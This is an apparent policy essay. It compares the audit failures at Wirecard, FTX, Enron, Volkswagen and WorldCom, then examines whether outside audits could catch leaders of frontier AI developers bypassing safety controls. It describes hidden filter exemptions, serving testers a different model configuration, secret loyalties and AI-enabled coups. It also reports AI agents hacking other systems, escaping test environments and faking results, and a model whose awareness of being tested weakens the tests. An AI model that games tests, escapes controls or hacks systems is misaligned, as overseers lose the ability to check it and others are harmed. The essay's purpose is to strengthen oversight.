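An audit fails through negligence when existing standards would have been enough if the auditor had followed them. It fails through dependence when the auditor saw enough to object but had a reason not to, such as its fees or its own earlier advice. It fails because of its design when the checkers followed the rules, but the rules required them to measure the wrong thing or trust the wrong source. The distinction matters because a fine may improve a negligent firm's next audit but won't fix a badly designed test.

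| | FTX | Wirecard | Enron | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Balance check and automatic liquidation | Matching recorded cash with the bank's records | Ban on executives profiting from firms that traded with Enron | Emissions test, and a duty to disclose devices that affect it |
| Bypass | Code that exempted Alameda | Invented balances, confirmed by a trustee | Waivers for Fastow, then secret guarantees | Software that recognised the test |
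| Highest person shown to have ordered or approved it | Bankman-Fried, chief executive (convicted) | Bellenhaus, head of the Dubai subsidiary (by his own account); verdict on Braun pending | Lay and the board (waivers); Fastow, finance chief (guarantees) | Hadler, head of engine development (convicted, not yet final) |
| What the checker examined | Annual accounts | Annual accounts | Annual accounts and controls | Cars on rollers |
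| Who supplied the evidence | FTX | Wirecard, its partners and the trustee | Enron, partly on Andersen's advice | Volkswagen |
| What exposed it | A leaked balance sheet and a rush of withdrawals | Journalists, then two Philippine banks | Losses too large to hide, then journalists | A university's road test, then regulators who withheld approval |

In all four cases the company or its associates supplied nearly all the evidence. Honest companies do the same, so this alone cannot explain the failures. A more useful question is which procedure would have exposed each bypass with the least effort, and whether the checker had reason and authority to use it at the time.

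### Wirecard and the letter EY did not send

Negligence explains most of the Wirecard case. The simplest check would have been a letter to OCBC, the Singapore bank where the trustee supposedly kept the cash. According to The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years*, a person briefed on the details said OCBC received no query from EY about Wirecard between 2016 and 2018, and that the trustee had no escrow account there. An honest reply would therefore have exposed the fraud. A senior auditor at another firm compared the procedure to "day-one training at audit school".

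EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee. This is a weak excuse, because the trustee could have allowed the bank to answer.

EY also had a specific reason to be suspicious. The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) describes how EY asked the trustee's firm, Citadelle, to confirm about €150 million. In March 2016, Citadelle's director accidentally revealed the truth, replying in writing that the firm had held no money for Wirecard at the end of 2015. When EY asked Wirecard to clarify, the company's head of accounting, now one of Braun's co-defendants, answered that the reply covered only "direct cash" and not "trustee cash", and that a second confirmation would surely follow, which it did the same day.

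Singapore prosecutors say Marsalek supplied the wording for the new letters (Alkhatib, 2025, *Prosecution calls for up to 10 years' jail for S'porean*). In September 2025 a court there convicted the director of falsifying 13 letters, which covered nearly €1.1 billion. EY did not know about Marsalek's part, but it had two contradictory statements from the same source and accepted the one its client preferred.

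Extra audit hours help little if auditors use them to check the same kind of document. The National's *EY partner says firm fell victim to criminals at Wirecard* reported that an EY partner later told German politicians the firm had put more people and hours into the 2018 accounts and had found no basis for refusing to clear them. The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report* said that Wambach, the German parliament's investigator, found that EY had apparently confirmed the 2018 revenue of Wirecard's business partners only indirectly, through letters from those partners and the trustee. He thought EY should have examined two of the partners' payment systems.

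EY's dependence on Wirecard is a less convincing explanation. EY earned nearly €10 million from Wirecard's audits over a decade and wanted more clients in the DAX, but there is no good evidence that it knew the money was missing. It also had the authority to insist on proof, as it showed in 2020 when it got an answer from the Philippine banks and refused to sign off on the accounts.

### FTX's lowest balances

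At FTX, Prager Metis could have asked for a list of customer accounts sorted from lowest balance to highest, and had its own staff watch an FTX engineer run the query. An exchange's largest liability is what it owes its customers, so an auditor has to test those balances anyway. Alameda would probably have been at the top of the list, far below zero, and the obvious next question would have been why the software had not liquidated it.

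The auditors had a reason to look, because the standards they claimed to follow warn that related-party deals may serve to hide the theft of assets, as the SEC noted in its order against Decker. They also had the authority to insist on it, because a private company that wants audited accounts for its investors needs the auditor's signature. FTX might have doctored the list, just as it falsified documents about its revenue, but doctoring a live database in front of an auditor is harder than backdating a contract.

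Negligence explains why nobody understood how much Alameda was borrowing, but it explains less well why nobody found the exemptions. An audit of accounts is designed to test year-end amounts, and a permission such as Alameda's $65 billion borrowing limit appears in the accounts only to the extent that it is used. Because of this design, a careful auditor could have found the debt, made FTX disclose it and still never have learned that Alameda was exempt from liquidation.

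### Enron and the limits of more evidence

For Chewco, the easiest check was a letter to Barclays asking for all the terms of its $11.4 million investment, including any security. Barclays' reply should have revealed the cash reserves that made Chewco's accounting wrong. Andersen had good reason to write, because the accounting depended on that money being at risk, and the American auditing standard of the time called for auditors to consider asking the other party to an unusual deal to confirm its terms.

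Yet an honest reply probably would not have changed much later on. By February 2001 Andersen's partners knew enough to object to Fastow's deals, some of which their own firm had helped design. They just had to tell the audit committee what they had told each other a week earlier, and the only risk was losing Enron as a client.

Andersen's dependence on Enron made better evidence less valuable, because an auditor with reasons to accept a doubtful structure can usually find a reading of the rules that permits it. The design of the accounting rules also contributed, since the 3 per cent rule let companies leave entities out of their accounts even when outsiders owned very little of them. Negligence explains only parts of the case, such as Andersen's failure to follow up the cash it had traced in JEDI's records.

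### Volkswagen and the published test

Volkswagen's bypass escaped the official test because the test was designed around a published speed pattern. A road test eventually exposed the problem, but regulators could have found it more cheaply by putting a car on the same rollers and driving it to an unpublished pattern, much as CARB did in 2015.

Regulators had reason to run extra tests before the scandal, because truck makers had been caught gaming a laboratory test in 1998. They apparently had the authority too, since the EPA announced extra tests within a week of the scandal without waiting for a new law. Volkswagen could fairly have complained about failing a test it had never seen, so a bad result could not simply have replaced the official one. But it would have entitled regulators to ask why the same engine behaved so differently in the two tests.

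The regulators' failure to catch Volkswagen's bypass had little to do with dependence, since Volkswagen did not pay them for a favourable result. One could accuse them of negligence for trusting manufacturers after 1998, but they didn't skip any step their procedure required.

### How WorldCom's internal auditors found $3.8 billion

WorldCom, an American telephone company, is a useful contrast because two groups of auditors had the chance to examine the same false entries. Andersen, its outside auditor until 2002, missed them, but the company's internal auditors found them within weeks of starting to look.

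*Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) is the fullest account, written for WorldCom's board by three directors who joined after the scandal. Andersen's staff refused to talk to them, and they saw only some of the firm's documents, so the report gives only part of Andersen's side.

WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the fees for carrying calls and data over other companies' networks. Its executives wanted to report these at about 42 per cent of revenue, but they often exceeded 50 per cent. In 1999 and 2000 the executives closed most of the gap by releasing about $3.3 billion that WorldCom had set aside to pay its bills. When that ran out, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff record line costs as assets. *Compensation and Governance at WorldCom* (2002) puts the amounts recorded this way at $3.1 billion in 2001 and $0.8 billion in the first quarter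 of 2002.

A company deducts an expense from profit immediately but spreads the cost of an asset over the asset's useful life. If WorldCom had $800 million of line costs in one quarter, those costs should have reduced that quarter's profit by $800 million. If it recorded them as an asset with a ten-year life (an invented figure), they would reduce that quarter's profit by only $20 million.

The method was crude. After a quarter ended, accountants entered huge, often round amounts based on an email, a spoken order or a Post-it note. One entry in July 2001 was for exactly $560,000,000. The investigators found more than $9 billion of false or unsupported entries in total.

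Andersen spent roughly 15,000 hours on WorldCom's 2001 audit and rated the company a "maximum risk" client. At a meeting in June 2001, its team listed false capital spending and late manual entries among the ways managers could commit fraud, but judged both unlikely and left the audit plan unchanged. Andersen relied mainly on WorldCom's controls. It also treated steady figures as reassuring, although the purpose of the fraud was to hold the cost ratio steady.

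Andersen also asked repeatedly for access to the computerised general ledger, where the entries were easy to see. The controller, David Myers, refused. Andersen accepted this and apparently never told the audit committee. Every quarter it accepted a letter from WorldCom's leaders stating that they had given Andersen all their financial records, though it had good reason to know this was untrue.

Cynthia Cooper, who led internal audit, was in a formally weaker position. Her department reported mostly to Sullivan and mainly reviewed operations, leaving the accounts to Andersen. In 2001 it had come across the problem without recognising it. A draft chart of capital spending included $2.3 billion for "Corporate", and the team cut most of this from its final report, with a footnote that mentioned line costs.

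In May 2002 Cooper brought forward a follow-up audit of capital spending. On May 29 a colleague told her team that part of a discrepancy came from "prepaid capacity", which had been running at about $800 million a quarter. Myers emailed to ask what there was to audit. Sullivan told Cooper that the entries were line costs. He asked her to wait until the third quarter and then examine only the second quarter, because management had some things to "clean up". He was planning a restructuring that could have absorbed the false assets, so the delay might have hidden the evidence.

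Cooper carried on, and Gene Morse, one of her managers, got into the journal system and quickly found the first entry. Robert Pierson, who worked in operations, had independently found such entries in about ten minutes. On June 17 Cooper and a colleague asked the accountant who had made one of the entries to explain it. The accountant referred them to her boss, who referred them to Myers. Myers admitted that he had no support for the entries and said he would not create any.

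WorldCom had just replaced Andersen with KPMG, whose partner rejected Sullivan's accounting. On June 24, 2002, Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts, and WorldCom announced the false entries the next day. It fired Sullivan and went bankrupt within a month. CBS News reported that the collapse cost shareholders about $180 billion. Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive until that April, later received a 25-year prison sentence.

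An ordinary audit could have caught the WorldCom fraud. Cooper's team needed only the ledger and a willingness to keep asking, not forensic skills that Andersen lacked. The simplest procedure would have been to search the ledger for large manual entries made after the end of a quarter. If WorldCom still refused access, Andersen could have gone to the audit committee or withheld its opinion.

Negligence therefore explains a lot, but Andersen may also have accepted WorldCom's refusals because it depended on the company's fees. From 1999 to 2001, WorldCom paid Andersen $7.8 million for auditing the group's accounts and about $50 million for consulting, tax and litigation work. Unlike at Enron, there is no evidence that Andersen knew about the false entries, and both Sullivan and Myers told KPMG that Andersen didn't know.

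Cooper's success also depended on timing. Ebbers had left, a director on the audit committee encouraged her, and KPMG had no earlier opinion to defend. A year earlier, Sullivan might have been able to stop her.

### Were these cases bound to make auditors look bad?

Famous scandals are a poor sample of audits, and Andersen, the auditor in two of these five cases, may have been an unusually bad auditor. Beasley and three colleagues counted 87 sanctions against auditors in SEC fraud investigations from 1998 to 2010. CFO magazine reported that national firms accounted for 35 per cent of the cases, or about 30, and that nine of those involved Andersen.

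Larger samples point to similar mistakes. Accounting Today's *Study Examines Role of Auditors in Financial Fraud* reports that the most common failings in that study were too little evidence, too little care and too little scepticism. *Top 10 Audit Deficiencies* (Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson, 2001), an earlier review of 45 SEC actions, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 80 per cent of them. But these samples include only cases in which the SEC thought auditors had done something wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how common poor auditing is. There were 87 sanctions in 13 years, fewer than seven a year, while about 9,500 companies and other entities file accounts with the SEC each year.

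Selection bias also weakens the critics' case, because it makes cheap audit procedures look more effective than they are. All of these bypasses came to light, so they probably left more traces than the average bypass. Frauds that no letter or database query could expose may never have become scandals. Wirecard therefore doesn't show that one letter to a bank would expose most frauds.

### How much is hindsight?

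Warning signs look more obvious to people who know what happened next, an effect called hindsight bias. Anderson, Jennings and colleagues point out in *The mitigation of hindsight bias in judges' evaluation of auditor decisions* that auditors have to decide without knowing the outcome, while courts judge them with that knowledge. Strohmaier and colleagues found the bias among legal professionals who assessed the directors of a failed company. In an experiment described in *Evaluation of auditor decisions*, 65 American judges rated auditors' work significantly lower than 58 auditors did. The researchers attributed this difference to what each group expects of an audit, so it is not by itself evidence of hindsight bias.

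Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* argues that a bad outcome can still be legitimate evidence of a bad decision. It is hard to decide how much weight to give that evidence. One reasonable test is to count only the warnings that someone wrote down at the time or that the auditing standards already covered, which leaves out any that nobody could have recognised before the collapse.

The criticism of EY passes this test easily. The trustee's written denial dates from 2016, and auditors had known for years why they should choose the address for a confirmation request themselves. At Parmalat, the Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, managers had given the auditors the address of one of the company's lawyers (Fortune, 2020). The criticism of Andersen also passes, because its own staff had recorded their doubts about Enron's deals and had identified WorldCom's method as a risk a year before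 Cooper found it.

The FTX case is less clear. It was obvious in 2021 that auditors needed to understand a related party's debts, but few accountants would have thought to ask whether the exchange's software contained a secret exemption for one customer. Hindsight probably makes Volkswagen's regulators look worse than they were, since even the researchers who commissioned the road test had expected the cars to be clean.

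## Could leaders of an AI developer do the same, and would today's audits notice?

Nobody has proved that the leaders of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains some of the most capable AI models, ordered staff to bypass a safety control. But such a company could carry out an equivalent of each of the four bypasses with tools it already has, and few outsiders would be able to notice.

### The four bypasses at an AI developer

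AI developers usually keep logs of how people use their models and run safety filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Engineers can exempt an account or an internal model from both, much as FTX's engineers exempted Alameda. They often have a good reason. Researchers who want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon need a version that does not refuse, and business customers may ask the developer not to store their conversations. But an exemption can outlast its reason, as Alameda's did. If the exempt account belongs to the chief executive and has no logs, an auditor will have no record of how it was used.

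A developer could copy Volkswagen by giving testers one configuration and users another. A chatbot's behaviour depends on the trained model, its filters and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation). The developer could give testers a version with stricter filters, or one trained to fail at dangerous tasks, and then release a different one. Developers constantly change their products for ordinary reasons, so a difference between the two versions would not prove cheating.

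Wirecard's auditors relied on documents from the company and its associates. Outsiders likewise rely mostly on an AI developer to tell them about its training runs and its internal use of models. An AI developer would more likely leave something out, such as a more capable model that only its own staff use, than invent something as Wirecard did.

Leaders of an AI developer could bypass controls as Enron's did, by approving an exception through the proper channels. Most large developers have published a policy on the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. A board could waive part of that policy for a model that is running late, as Enron's board waived its code of conduct for Fastow, and the minutes would show that everyone had followed the procedure. The company may not even need a waiver, because it can change its own policy.

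### Why the stakes could be higher

The earlier bypasses cost people money or polluted the air. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. They describe three dangers:

- Political and military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build a secret loyalty into systems that other people, such as an army, then adopt.
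- A few senior people could keep for themselves AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons development.

An AI model with a secret loyalty that gets through security testing would work like Volkswagen's defeat device. Giving leaders exclusive access to a model would be a far more dangerous version of Alameda's exemption from FTX's controls.

If AI agents replaced staff and bypassed controls without objecting, the company would also lose the people who tend to expose a bypass, because nobody would be left to refuse, complain or testify. Bankman-Fried needed Wang and Singh to write the code, and both later testified against him. Musk needed Twitter's security staff to give outsiders access, and they found a way to avoid doing it.

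Forethought, the research group that published this forecast, limits it to AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills needed to seize power. Some critics doubt that human plotters and disobedient AI are separate problems. A plotter would have to trust the AI with real power and would have few people left to watch it, so a human coup could easily end with the AI in charge. Another response is that developers can reduce the danger by training internal models that are useful but still refuse some orders, and by deleting any fully obedient version after testing it. That seems sensible, but a leader with the authority to make exceptions could order staff to keep the obedient version.

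Better audits would be worthwhile even if there were no risk of a coup, because a developer that skipped a safety test to beat a competitor might release a model that helps criminals break into hospitals' computer systems.

### Grok's rewritten instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt used on the social network X by Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. Grok began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, often in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement reprinted by VentureBeat, xAI said the change was unauthorised and broke its policies. It also admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025).

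By xAI's own account, this was a control bypass, but the company did not say who was responsible. No public evidence shows that Musk or any other leader ordered the change, though people suspected him because he had made similar claims about South Africa. The Decoder (2025) pointed out that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

xAI promised extra checks and began publishing Grok's prompts. In July it changed the instructions itself, telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reported. A change that the company makes openly is not a bypass, however much people dislike it. Publishing the prompts is a good control, though outsiders still have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok receives.

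### OpenAI's safety board

OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. He returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said in a 2024 interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, another warning sign for the directors was that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had offered GPT-4 to users in India before OpenAI's internal safety board reviewed it.

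The most specific allegation came in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When asked, she said she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She also complained that he would say one thing to one person and the opposite to another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*).

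OpenAI's chairman answered Toner in 2024 by citing a law firm's review, which had concluded that product safety concerns were not the reason for Altman's dismissal. At the trial, OpenAI argued that Musk was mainly trying to undermine a competitor to xAI (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*). A former employee who had testified about OpenAI's safety record also agreed, when questioned by OpenAI's lawyers, that she thought its approach was better than xAI's. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal (KTVU's *Live updates* (2026)). The case was about OpenAI's mission and structure, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati was right about the safety board.

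Her testimony is the closest thing to evidence that the head of an AI developer tried to get a model around a safety control. She describes a method like that of the finance director who assures a supervisor that someone senior has already checked the invoice. She testified under oath about a conversation she took part in. But this is one person's account, she now runs another AI company, and her statement does not establish that the model skipped the review.

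### Llama 4's two versions

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public ranking in which visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The announcement, quoted by Willison, attributed the score to an "experimental chat version". Tsai's *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks* reports that the version people could download ranked 32nd.

LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted. But Meta did not point out that the model it was giving away was different from the one tested. LMArena complained that Meta should have been clearer, and it tightened its own rules. A Meta vice-president denied a separate accusation that the company had trained the models on benchmark tests.

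The episode shows how easily a tested model can differ from the released one. Outsiders discovered the difference by testing the public version, much as the West Virginia team had with Volkswagen. The episode is weak evidence of anything worse, because a popularity ranking is not a safety control and Meta disclosed the special version, though only in the small print.

### Hacks and dismissals in 2026

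In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents hacked into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. News of a second hack, into Australia's national health-care system, emerged in September. The Australian government says OpenAI did not report it for 84 days, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. In the same article Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company was failing on safety.

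AI agents did the hacking, so these were not bypasses ordered by executives. The 84-day delay is more relevant, since a company that keeps quiet about an incident may be hiding a failed control. But the delay may have had a less sinister reason, and nobody has shown that a leader ordered it.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). The three, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied in an open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that OpenAI had dismissed them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier, and that colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts. They denied being the source of a press leak. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that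 tests AI models, during the investigation of the Hugging Face hack.

The public evidence does not settle whether OpenAI had good grounds for the firings. Even if it did, they could make a future bypass harder to discover, because employees expose more corporate frauds than auditors do. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, saw the firings as proof of the risks of self-policing. Twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep OpenAI's pause on a model in place until there was independent oversight (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*).

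None of these events, from Grok to the firings, is a proven case of leaders ordering controls bypassed while an outside audit stayed clean. Such a case was hardly possible because, as far as the public knows, no outsider was auditing whether these companies followed their own safety rules.

### Testing the model, not the company

Most outside checks on AI developers are tests of their models. Private groups and government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, try to get a model to do something dangerous, sometimes before its release. This helps show what the model can do. But the testers usually have to take the company's word that they have the same model and filters that everyone else will get, and they cannot see which accounts are exempt from the filters.

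In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed outside assessments as of December 2025. They found that these focus on models and pay comparatively little attention to the company's risk management, safety culture and platform controls. Most assessors have the same access as ordinary users. Assessments are one-off, although companies keep changing their systems. Participation is voluntary, the contracts are usually confidential, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published.

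Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, and would benefit if audits became common. But they are criticising their own field. Their criticism also fits the events above, since no amount of testing would have shown an outsider whether Altman misled Murati.

A model can also make a test less reliable even if no executive interferes. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

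### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews go further than model testing because they examine a company's argument that its models are safe. Brundage and colleagues count METR's first such review among the earliest audits to reach even the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the group's procedure in unusual detail.

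Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft and other internal documents. METR then asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that it had not trained the model to hide a dangerous capability, and that the model had no abilities that could be accessed only by means METR did not know about. A false confirmation of either could conceal a version of Volkswagen's trick. The list works like a management representation letter, but METR improved on it by asking Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object.

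METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published. That person's account broadly matched the company's. A single interview offers little reassurance, because if ten of a thousand employees knew about a bypass, one random interview would have a 1 per cent chance of reaching any of them.

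METR's follow-up questions worked better. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because it could train a model to leave its actual reasoning out of what it writes. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised its report. This looks like an error rather than fraud, and it came to light because Anthropic was willing to check, whereas a dishonest company could have repeated its first answer. METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models, which are the figures a company would have to falsify to hide a training run.

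METR was harsher in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The case relied partly on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion on other grounds but said Anthropic's evidence did not support it, which was blunter than anything Andersen's partners told Enron's audit committee.

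These reviews show that an outsider can criticise an AI developer in public and still get access. But they would probably miss a bypass ordered by a leader, because METR was not looking for one. The sabotage report covers nine ways a model might do harm on its own initiative, including poisoning training data and running unauthorised copies of itself, but it does not cover an executive switching off the logs.

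The reviews also depend on someone asking for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. The trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to Zvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

After the Hugging Face hack, METR called for independent investigations of serious incidents, with outside experts able to run the models involved and analyse their training data (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). It had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. This proposal, too, focuses on misconduct by the AI rather than by management.

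### Security certifications

Security certifications do cover the company. The most common in the United States is the SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the controls that protect customers' data. Managers describe the system and its controls, and the accountants test whether the controls meet criteria set by their professional body. In the more thorough version, they also test whether the controls worked over a period of months.

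Such an examination might catch what happened at xAI. The accountants would take a sample of software changes and look for evidence that someone had reviewed each one. If the sample included the change of May 14, they would find no proper approval.

They would be much less likely to catch what happened at FTX. Suppose an AI company's chief executive asks the head of engineering to exempt an account from the safety filters. An engineer files a request, the head of engineering approves it, and the change goes live. The accountants see a request, an approval and a matching change, so they conclude that the control worked. They check whether the company authorised the change, not whether it was a good idea. The company also decides which systems the audit covers, and may leave out the computers it uses to train new models.

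A newer international standard for managing AI, ISO 42001, requires a company to have a process for assessing and handling risks. But the certifier does not test whether the company's models are safe, and certification does not make the process harder for a leader to bypass.

### What the law requires

Three American states and the European Union have rules for frontier AI developers. The state laws' strictest duties apply to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

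| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | August 2025, voluntary |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly independent audit | Outside tests of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
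| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes | Signatories promise not to retaliate |

California and New York rely on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and describe how they use outside assessors, but they do not have to use any, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The final version of New York's law dropped an earlier draft's audit requirement and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It does give rule-making and enforcement powers to the state's financial regulator (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). That regulator has long experience of supervising companies that might lie to it.

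The European code offers developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Brundage and colleagues, it fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, while the California and New York laws cover the first two only in part. Signatories normally have to let independent evaluators test their riskiest models, and the European Commission can demand documents and fine companies that break the Act. But the code does not provide a regular outside audit of whether leaders follow the company's own rules, because the evaluators test models rather than leaders' conduct.

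There is no comparable federal law. In September 2026 President Trump and technology executives agreed on a framework that calls for controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Musk compared the framework to "grading each other's homework".

The reporting deadlines might not have applied, though they sound strict next to the 84 days in Australia. In Illinois, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe, and the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls can also qualify if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Hacking into a health system without hurting anyone could easily fall outside the definition, as could an executive's decision to switch off a safety filter.

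### What an Illinois auditor may see

Illinois is the only one of the three states whose law requires independent audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's main section, which requires developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a possible next phase of AI regulation, in which third parties verify what companies disclose.

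The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives auditors fairly generous access on paper. They must receive "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The developer may require auditors to read the materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. "Materials" could well include source code and logs, but the Act does not mention interviewing staff, running the models or searching the company's systems directly, so auditors may have to know what to ask for. WorldCom's controller refused to let Andersen into the general ledger, and an AI developer could similarly argue that its list of exempt accounts is not reasonably necessary.

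The rules on independence are thinner. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Arthur Andersen might well have met these conditions at Enron. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and the Act does not limit how many years the same firm may stay or expressly stop it from selling the developer other services. It also creates no body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work.

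No clause expressly requires the auditor to look for deception, but two provisions could imply such a duty. The first requires the audit to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which in financial auditing include standards on fraud and management override. It is unclear how those would apply to an AI company, since they were written for financial accounts, and Prager Metis also claimed to follow them at FTX. The second is more promising. The section under audit forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about the company's compliance with its framework, so an auditor who checks compliance with the whole section should ask whether the company has told the truth.

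The Act also requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff enough power to carry out its policies. This is sensible to check, but the executives at FTX and Enron had too much power. The Act does not mention the risk that an executive will circumvent oversight, though it requires the framework to address the risk that a model will.

The Act protects employees who work on safety risks from retaliation when they report violations to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The outside auditor is not on that list, so an employee who tells the auditor about a bypass may have less protection than one who calls the attorney general. Employees can also report anonymously through an internal channel. Those reports go to the company's officers and directors every quarter, but a report is withheld from any officer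 or director accused in it.

The company must publish a summary of the audit and a redacted copy of the report. If it breaks the law, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Publicity may be a stronger deterrent, but only if the auditor finds a problem.

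### What a stock-market listing would add

An AI developer that sells shares to the public in the United States must publish audited accounts. If it is large, it normally also needs the separate opinion on internal controls, starting with its second annual report. That opinion covers only controls over financial reporting, so the auditor tests who can change the payment system but doesn't test who can change a safety filter.

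If an executive exempts an internal model from logging, no money moves and nobody makes an entry in the ledger. The exemption matters to the accounts only if it could cost the company a material sum, for example through lawsuits. An auditor who knew about the exemption would have to consider that risk, but none of the usual procedures would uncover it. The auditor also checks whether the rest of the annual report contradicts the accounts, but does not have to verify what it says about safety.

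A listing would still help a little. Executives would have to certify the company's public reports, and the SEC could sue over misleading statements about safety, as it did over Facebook's statements about the misuse of data. But Volkswagen was listed and had its accounts audited throughout the years it used the defeat device. The cheating first affected those accounts in September 2015, when Volkswagen announced it would set aside about €6.5 billion, four days after the EPA made the violation public.

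## What would an audit need to catch a bypass ordered by an AI developer's leaders?

An auditor looking for a bypass ordered by a company's leaders has to consider that they may be lying. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust.

### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Duration | Access | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
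| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through a customer-style interface; a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; records of computing and decisions; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety; any system, decision or relevant employee | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
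| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and short-notice visits | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates are forecasts from January 2026. At that time, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was infeasible. Their dates for both assumed that significant investment would come soon.

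In an AAL-1 audit, a small team runs its own tests on one system and reads what the company provides. The team can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. According to the proposal, an audit at this level cannot detect "any intentional concealment".

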